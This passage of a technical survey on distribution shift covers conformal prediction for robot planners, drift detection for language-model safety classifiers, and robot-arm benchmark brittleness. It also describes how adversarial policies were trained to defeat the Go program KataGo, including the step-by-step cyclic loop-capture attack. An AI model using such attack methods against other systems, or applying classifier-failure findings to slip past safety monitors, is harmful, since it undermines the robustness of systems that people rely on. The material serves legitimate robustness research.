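| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, which makes all its probabilities more extreme or less so. Engineers choose the constant on held-out data. The method worked well on the original photographs and on light corruption, but a constant that suited clean photographs did not suit badly damaged ones. On advertising data, temperature scaling made the predictions under shift slightly worse.

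Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the results of many runs. It matched the ensemble on typical corruptions of the small photographs but not on the worst ones. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's advantage. Doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone.

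Even the best method did poorly when many inputs belonged to no known category. In a test with DNA sequences, the networks had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the test data also included sequences from 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Conformal prediction with 19 cases

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which turns confidence scores into sets of answers with a chosen error rate, even if the scores themselves are badly calibrated. Suppose the right option may be missing from the set in at most 10% of cases, and the engineers have 19 past scenarios with the right option marked. They would proceed as follows:

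1. For each scenario, calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little probability.
2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Add one to the number of scenarios and multiply by the desired success rate, rounding up if necessary. Here, 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. Take the 18th smallest score as the threshold.
5. In a new scenario, calculate 1 minus the confidence for every option and keep those at or below the threshold.

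If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.3 to stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

The right option in the new scenario also has a score, which makes 20 scores in all. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The probability that it takes one of the first 18 places, which are at or below the threshold, is 18/20, or 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof and shows that without ties the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases.

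This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, so KnowNo also reached its target with GPT-3.5. A poor model often gives the right option low confidence. This raises the threshold score, so more options stay in the set and the robot asks for help more often.

The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one collection of scenarios meet this condition, and Ren and colleagues drew both their calibration and test scenarios that way. Their results therefore show that KnowNo handles ambiguity, but not how well it handles distribution shift.

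Exchangeability can also fail in less obvious ways. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used conformal prediction to estimate the remaining life of simulated jet engines. Because remaining life is a number, each prediction set is an interval, and the target was for 95% of intervals to contain the true value. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, the simplest conformal method achieved 96% on new engines. When they instead set aside random measurements from engines that the model had also trained on, it achieved only 90%, because familiar engines are easier to predict than new ones. For the same reason, a robot's threshold calibrated on 400 scenarios from one household could be unreliable in another.

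### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over both new cases and the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With only 19 calibration cases, about one set in twelve would give a threshold with a true success rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks, and made the threshold stricter. To be 99% certain that a fixed set of 400 gives a success rate of at least 85%, engineers have to aim for about 89%.

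A robot can also meet its target on average while making many errors in one group of cases. For example, 80% of its instructions might be clear and 20% vague. If its set contains the right option for 97.5% of the clear instructions and 60% of the vague ones, it meets a 90% target exactly. Lawal and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the chosen rate for every possible input from a limited number of examples. Most inputs never occur in the calibration data, so those data can't show how often the model is wrong about them.

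Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because the robot's choices affect what it encounters next and the steps of one task are not exchangeable. KnowNo treats a whole task as a single case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If the right option is in the set at every step and the person always picks it, the robot stays on the course of correct actions that the calibration tasks followed.

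Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but disliked doughnuts and sweets. The model had information about only some of these preferences. Over 50 trials, the robot asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. Its plans were right in 76% of the trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked.

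The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly and that the text description of the scene is accurate. If the camera software mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, the language model receives a false description and the calibration doesn't correct for it.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift by giving each calibration case an importance weight, as in domain adaptation. With the cases sorted from lowest score to highest, the threshold is the score at which their cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score counts as infinitely high because nobody knows the right answer yet.

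Suppose the three highest of the 19 scores come from vague instructions and the other 16 from clear ones. The robot moves to a home where vague instructions are twice as common relative to clear ones, so vague instructions get a weight of 2 and clear ones a weight of 1. With a new vague instruction included, the total weight is 16 + 6 + 2 = 24, and 90% of that is 21.6. The lowest 18 scores have a combined weight of 20 and all 19 have a weight of 22, so the threshold moves up from the 18th score to the 19th.

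If vague instructions are three times as common, the total weight is 16 + 9 + 3 = 28, and 90% of that is 25.2. All 19 scores together weigh only 25, so no finite threshold is high enough. The set must include every option, so the robot always asks for help when an instruction is vague.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, the intervals from ordinary conformal prediction contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the test data resembled the calibration data. This coverage fell to 82.2% when the team made some kinds of measurement more common in the test data. The exact weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled test data raised it to 91.0%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same method to label shift.

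Weighting makes the results vary more from one calibration set to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases make up much of the total. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with a weight of 3, that is 25² / 43, so the 19 cases count as about 14.5. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls weighted conformal prediction the standard tool for covariate shift, but the method's usual guarantee is an average over calibration sets. A stricter target can turn it into a guarantee that holds for one fixed set with high probability.

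The method is of little use when the new cases lie outside the range of the old ones. Lawal and colleagues tested it on five engineering datasets with this kind of shift. In one, the task was to predict the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. On average, the method gave an infinitely wide interval, which is effectively no answer, for 98% of the new cases. That is the right response, since the calibration data contain no information about the model's errors on such cases. However, it gave finite intervals for 3% of the older concrete, and only 67% of those contained the true value, against a target of 95%.

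Under a milder shift, where the old and new cases overlapped, the intervals it did give contained the true value about 95% of the time. It still declined to answer for 76% of the cases in the smallest dataset. Using the exact weights didn't reduce the refusals, so they were caused by the small effective number of calibration cases, not by errors in estimating the weights.

Estimated weights can also fail without visible signs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the method to classifiers that detect harmful requests to language models. For three of the four classifiers, the program that estimated the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. Every old case therefore received the minimum weight, and the weighting had no effect. Compressing each input's description to 32 numbers made the separation harder and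 raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. Leong checked this on only one type of shift.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method raises or lowers the threshold according to its recent mistakes. If α is the target error rate, the method uses a working error rate α_t at step t and updates it by

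α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and the team's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the working rate stays level only if one set in ten misses.

The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. After T steps, it differs from the target by at most

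(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value of the working rate. If that is also 0.1, the limit is 181/T. After 10,000 steps the error rate must lie within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, but after 1,000 steps it could still be as high as 28%. A robot that carried out 20 tasks a day would need 500 days to reach 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate from day to day. Its success rate over two-year windows stayed close to the 90% target for all 12 stocks they examined. A version with a fixed error rate was far off the target for some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

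The long-run average doesn't limit the number of errors in any one week or for any one kind of case. Nine sets that contain every possible answer, followed by one empty set, would also have an error rate of 10%. The method also needs to know the right answer after every step. A stock forecast can be checked against the next day's price, but a robot that acts without asking may never find out that the person wanted something else.

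The step size is hard to choose. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a small step adapts slowly and lists four later methods that address this. A large step makes the sets swing between too small and too large. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), much of the original theory beyond the long-run average also assumes fixed calibration scores, although the scores should be updated with recent data under distribution shift.

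### A threshold that no right answer reached

A model can stay accurate on new data even when its confidence scores no longer fit the threshold set on the old data. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested language models that sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack. Li trained and calibrated each of six models on one dataset, had it classify 2,000 examples from another, and also ran the test with the datasets swapped.

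In all 12 tests, the prediction set never contained the true category. The model's top choice was right between 0.6% and 78% of the time, depending on the test. Even where it was usually right, the models had been so confident on the familiar data that the threshold was too high for the new data. In one test, an option needed a confidence of 0.988 to enter the set, but the highest confidence in a true category was 0.866.

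An operator could at least have noticed this failure without knowing any of the right answers, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. Empty sets are rare on familiar data, since each one counts as an error. But a rule like KnowNo's, which asks for help unless exactly one option remains, would have sent almost every case to a person. The same burden arises when a whole fleet of robotaxis asks for help at once. The rule would also have missed some errors. In one test, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and all of those contained only wrong categories.

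Shift is often less obvious, so engineers may want an automatic alarm. Leong's program compared the latest 100 scores of a safety classifier with 100 scores from before the shift. For every possible score, it calculated the share of each group at or below that score, and it raised an alarm if the two shares differed by too much at any score. Over 800 runs with four classifiers, five types of shift and two group sizes, it detected 86.8% of the shifts without a false alarm on a matching stream without shift. With groups of 100, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

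These shifts were fairly easy to detect because the requests went from harmless to mostly harmful. This kind of alarm also doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate, since it goes off even when the classifier correctly gives harmful requests high scores. On a realistic mixture of traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the engineers reset the alarm's threshold using similar traffic.

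### Rankings that change from dataset to dataset

It would help to know before a shift occurs which uncertainty estimate to trust. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, tuning each only on pre-shift data, as an engineer would have to. Without a shift, the conformal methods' intervals included the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval included it between 40% and 75% of the time on average. No method had the best score on more than two datasets, using a score that accounts for both errors and interval width.

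The reasons differed between methods. Tree-based models give the same prediction for everything beyond the range of their training data. For buildings with more glass than any in training, two of these models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed training buildings. The true average was 25.4. Only 2% to 4% of the tree-based intervals contained the true value. Conformal calibration didn't help because it widened the intervals by an amount suited to the less glazed buildings.

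Gaussian processes, which widen their intervals with distance from the training data, had the highest average coverage under severe shift. But on one dataset, an untuned version covered every case only by giving intervals twice as wide as the whole range of true values, too wide to be useful to an engineer. On another dataset, from an air-quality sensor in its first winter, the Gaussian processes did worst of all, with coverage of 71% to 72%. Ensembles usually gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but these were still too narrow, containing the true value only 60% of the time.

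Tuning could not identify the best method either. Improvements on held-out pre-shift data tended to carry over to mild shifts but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

Language models have the same problem with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals to predict whether its answer is right. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of them. Their score measures how well a probe ranks answers from most to least reliable, where 1 is the best possible ranking, 0 is random and a negative score is worse than random. These are results for short answers from the model Llama 3.1 8B:

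| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on several other datasets, some for the same task | Trained on one other dataset for the same task | Trained on several datasets for a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Probe of the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Probability of the answer (no training) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
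| Probe combined with probability | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two probes differ by only 0.09 on familiar data, so an engineer who tested them only on that data would have little warning that the last-layer probe does worse than chance on another task. The model's internal signals still contain information about correctness, since simple probes trained separately on each dataset can find it. But the same signals mean different things on different tasks, which is a concept shift for the probe.

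The probability the language model assigned to its own answer needs no training data, and it identified mistakes better than nearly every probe outside the probe's own dataset. Stacey and colleagues therefore combined it with the middle-layer probe and gave it more weight the further an input was from the probe's training data. This didn't work for long answers, such as summaries of news articles, where the answer's probability was no better than chance at identifying mistakes. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on long answers from familiar datasets and at most 0.12 on those from unfamiliar ones. The result depends partly on the grading method. When another language model judged correctness, the same probe still scored 0.08 to 0.14 on long answers from unfamiliar datasets.

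## A superhuman Go program and the opponents trained to beat it

An opponent can deliberately cause distribution shift by steering an agent into situations that its training hardly covered. The most thoroughly studied example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays at a superhuman level. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to beginners.

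In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Learning from games against itself

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches. It tries out promising moves and replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of visits measures the amount of search. The program learns by self-play:

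1. It plays a game against itself, using search to choose the moves for both sides.
2. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the moves that the search preferred, and its estimate of winning closer to the actual result.
3. The improved network plays the next games.

The network the researchers attacked had learned from about 57 million games, and KataGo's public training run had produced over 95 million by 2026. Even at 300 moves each, 57 million games contain only 17 billion of the roughly 10^172 possible positions. But the kind of positions matters more than the number. Two strong players avoid bad moves, so their games mostly contain positions that good play leads to. The two sides also have the same blind spots, so if the network can't tell that a certain kind of group is in danger, neither side will attack it and the mistake won't show up in the games.

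Programs trained by self-play are still very strong against normal opponents. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first person to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports.

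### Training against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is trained to make another agent fail, using ordinary actions in a shared environment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such policies against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its losses. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply.

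The attacker began with a small, random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later they increased the amount of search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained against this defended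 version, found a more serious weakness.

### A loop of stones

The second attack, which the researchers call cyclic, works as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones that KataGo can surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The attacker surrounds the loop from outside.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the loop and captures the whole of it, which decides the game.

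KataGo often has many chances to save the loop. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The rules and the best move in each position haven't changed, so the opponent has produced a covariate shift.

These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
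|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman above 128 visits. More search helps but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions that it could still have won, taken from games it lost. It chose a losing move in all five.

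Training the attacker took about 2,220 GPU days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker was still weak at Go in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that others ran on a public server, and also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Shin, a far stronger player using conventional strategy, had received a two-stone head start against KataGo. The two faced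 different versions of KataGo years apart, but their results show how much a player can gain by knowing a specific weakness.

### Average and worst-case performance

Average-case performance depends on how often each kind of opponent comes up. If p(o) is the share of games against opponent o and w(o) is KataGo's win rate against that opponent, its average win rate is

Σ p(o) × w(o)

Its worst-case win rate is the smallest w(o) over all possible opponents, however rare. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent, but one game in 10,000 is against a cyclic attacker that it beats only 3% of the time. Its average win rate is 99.99% and its worst-case win rate is at most 3%. Removing the weakness would raise the average by less than 0.01 percentage points, so training for the average does little to remove it. CoinRun agents could ignore the coin for the same reason when it is somewhere unusual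 in only a few training levels.

An attack gives only an upper limit on a Go program's worst-case win rate. If the program loses 97% of its games to one opponent, that rate is no higher than 3%. Beating that opponent later doesn't prove that the worst case has improved, because another opponent may win just as often as the first one did.

### Adding the attack to the training games

Adversarial training means training a system on failures found by searching for its weaknesses. In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using just 32 visits.

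Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against KataGo's newer networks, using about half as much computing as the original training had used. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing loops.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. The attacker won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against a May 2024 network, and it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Because the two attackers were different, the higher win rate doesn't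 mean that KataGo had become easier to beat.

They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't involve a loop. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the attacker's groups that had seemed lost survives. The attacker won 91% of games against the 2023 network at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

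In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, a KataGo developer explains that the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like those in the gift positions also occur fairly often in normal games, where they are harmless. The network's predictions for the gift positions didn't change when the developer changed the rule, so it had apparently learned the shortcut that the shape is safe.

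### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers were willing to give up some normal playing strength, which KataGo's developer had wanted to preserve.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits, after using 26% as much computing as that version. All the attackers captured loops, but the loops differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who understands the attack can handle these variations about equally well, but KataGo's defence against one variation did not reliably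 work against another.

KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to how much cyclic groups vary and how rarely they appear in self-play. A loop can be large or small, can have safe space inside it or none, and can be racing to capture another group. Normal groups vary just as much, but self-play explores them fairly well. The network gets too little practice with loops, and what it learns about other groups doesn't transfer well enough.

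### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is safe, and that this procedure fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

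A cyclic attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't fully explain the weakness. The researchers now suspect self-play itself, since always facing an equal opponent gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions, but they haven't tested this by training a program another way.

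A later design combines the two kinds of network. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this design greatly reduced the original cyclic attacker's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues, citing this work, describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. A newly trained attacker would be a harder test, as it was for KataGo.

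### What a successful patch proves

These results support the argument that fixing one failure does not show that a system is robust to others. The old attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, but after further training it won almost half. Those 50 games were weak evidence even about the old attacker, since winning none of them is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 6%.

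A patch can also introduce a new fault. The rule against early passing stopped the first attack completely, but it also forced KataGo to move in some positions where whoever moves first loses stones, so a player who is ahead should pass. Wang and colleagues accidentally trained an attacker that won by setting up such positions, although it lost when KataGo played without the rule.

Still, a defence can help against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against the final version of KataGo from the nine rounds, starting from an early stage of the original attacker. After about 1,400 GPU days, it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker, after about 1,200 GPU days, had won 94% at 4,096 visits against KataGo with only the passing rule. The nine rounds therefore made an unfamiliar attack much harder, provided that KataGo searched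 enough. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker learned to win even sooner than the original had.

It might be possible to make attacks require so much computing that they become impractical. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. Finding those attacks is difficult, because the attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Robotaxi developers similarly search for traffic scenarios that cause failures. The defender could also keep learning while it is under attack, since all of these attackers trained against a frozen program.

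### Opponents who never attack

The weakness hardly matters for most KataGo users. Players and professionals had used the program for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before their work. Anyone can download KataGo's networks, but finding the cyclic attack took about a million training games, far more computing than an ordinary opponent is likely to use. A developer who cares only about normal games could reasonably use the computing to make KataGo stronger instead of fixing the weakness.

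That changes once somebody has a reason to look for weaknesses, and an attack is much easier to copy than to discover. After the first results appeared, other people used cyclic attacks to beat several top Go programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. Keeping a system's code private makes its weaknesses harder to find, but it doesn't protect against a weakness the system shares with an open one.

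KataGo has also changed since Tseng and colleagues' tests. The strongest network listed on its website is a larger one, released in April 2026. The 2024 win rates don't apply directly to this network, and normal games against it would reveal little about whether it still has the weakness.

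## Robot arms tested on altered versions of their training tasks

Exposing KataGo's weakness took an opponent trained for the purpose, but many robot arms fail after ordinary changes, such as a bottle in a new place on the table or a camera at a new angle. These arms run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most VLAs start from a model that already connects images with text, and then learn to move the arm by imitating recorded demonstrations.

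LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023, became the usual test for these robot arms. Its 40 tasks, in four groups of ten, include putting a can of soup in a basket and putting a pot on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test uses the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training data. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice.

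Scores on such a test soon approached 100%. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. To find out how little a model needs for a high score, they built one with about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the well-known model OpenVLA. It can't read instructions and receives only a number that stands for the task. It still succeeded in 99.0%, 100% and 98.8% of trials in three of LIBERO's four task groups, where the best published scores were 99.8%, 100% and 99.5%. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it reached 92.4%, compared with 98.8%. Jiang and colleagues tuned it separately for each group and picked the best of several versions, which raises its scores a little. A capable robot would also do well on LIBERO, so a high score does little to show whether a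 model is capable.

### Moved bottles and moved cameras

Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further and tested three VLAs, the open-source OpenVLA and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. When only the positions changed, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%. π0.5, the newest, still had a success rate of 38% in one group of tasks. When the team shifted an object gradually, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it had moved about 0.2 simulator length units, and π0.5 at somewhat over 0.4.

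The arm typically went to the object's old position. When the salad dressing was missing, the arm still reached for its usual spot and closed the gripper on nothing. When a can of soup was there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured seven kinds of change separately, using 10,030 altered tasks. These are success rates for OpenVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning:

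| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 0.8% | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 58.8% | 79.5% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
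| All altered tasks | 15.6% | 53.6% | 69.6% |

Changing the camera view or starting pose lowered scores the most. Part of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm and keeps a close view of the object. A version without it scored 10.4% when the outside camera moved. The layout scores are much higher than the results in LIBERO-PRO, partly because they include tasks where the only change is extra clutter, which had little effect on most models. Moving the target object lowered their scores a lot.

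Changes also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. If a new camera view alone preserves 80% of successes and image noise alone preserves 70%, independent effects would preserve 56% when both are present (0.8 × 0.7). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each, and the results were consistently worse than independent effects would produce.

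In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added faults that a working robot might develop, such as late commands or wrong readings of its own position. They tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 trials including undisturbed ones. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% without disturbances to between 40% and 63% with them. Hiding 10% to 40% of the camera image did the most harm, and the models kept on average 33% of their normal success rate. They kept 39% when the reported gripper position was wrong and 48% when commands arrived one to five steps late. Extra objects on the table again did the least harm, and the models kept 78% of their normal success rate.

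Individual models differ widely from these averages. With the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, while a model called TBD-VLA kept about 68%. The ranking of the disturbances also depends on how strong each one is. LIBERO-MOR moves the camera by at most 5 centimetres and 15 degrees, while LIBERO-Plus can move it to twice its normal distance.

### Instructions that make no difference

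Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate surprisingly little in LIBERO-Plus, because the model often ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the success rate hardly changed in one group of tasks but dropped sharply in the group with long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to fetch the original object anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a string of random letters produced nearly the same movements as the real instruction.

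However, the text does affect some of these models. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one distracting clause to the correct instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, to less than 2% of their normal success rates. The other five models kept about 60% to 73% of theirs. A model that ignored the text couldn't fail this way. The two models may be responding to whether the instruction looks familiar rather than to what it means.

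Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the problem to the training data. A demonstration contains many images, each with its own movement, but only one instruction. They split the policy into two parts:

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | image, action)

Suppose a scene contains soup and sauce, and the robot fetches each in half of the demonstrations. Based on the image alone, each action then has a probability of 50%, so the model needs the instruction to choose between them. But if the robot always fetches the soup in that scene, fetching the sauce has a probability of zero based on the image alone, and multiplying by the second part can't change that. The scene becomes a shortcut that lets the model predict the action without using the instruction.

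Xu and colleagues therefore first trained the part of the network that produces movements on images and actions alone, then added text instructions in a second stage. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the model had a success rate of 84%, compared with 56% for the same design without the first stage. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped positions or a new target, it averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for OpenVLA and π0.

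### Memorisation and other explanations

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models replay memorised movements, which seems the best explanation for an arm that grasps at an object that isn't there. But a lower score on altered tasks doesn't prove memorisation by itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that the changes take a model outside its training distribution, so the drop may only mean that it generalises poorly.

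They separated the two explanations by testing models on new examples within the training range. On LIBERO, they drew fresh starting positions from the original generator and ran 10,000 trials for each of three models. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so these models had not just fitted the official test positions.

In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks could start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues placed the blocks at random within the training range, one model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. Poor generalisation to new conditions can't explain the loss, because the training data covered those positions. The models apparently suited the official test unusually well.

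Missing information may be another cause. SimplerEnv, a third benchmark, has a single fixed camera, which makes it hard to judge a block's height and distance. Two of the best models on this benchmark did much worse when the target block started on top of another block. This is consistent with a learned assumption that blocks always lie on the table, which is a different fault from replaying a stored movement.

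### Newer models on LIBERO-Plus

By late 2026, several models kept most of their score on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all the altered tasks, 2.1 points more than π0.5. *ZimaBlue* (2026), whose model first learned from large amounts of video, reports 86.7%. *StellaVLA* (2026) reaches 85.1% with a model that also receives a demonstration of the task along with the instruction. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 96.8% on standard LIBERO and 80.0% on the altered tasks. *Leap-VLA* (2026) has about the same total as OpenVLA-OFT but nearly opposite weaknesses:

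| Model | All changes | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| *RoboSeed* | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% |
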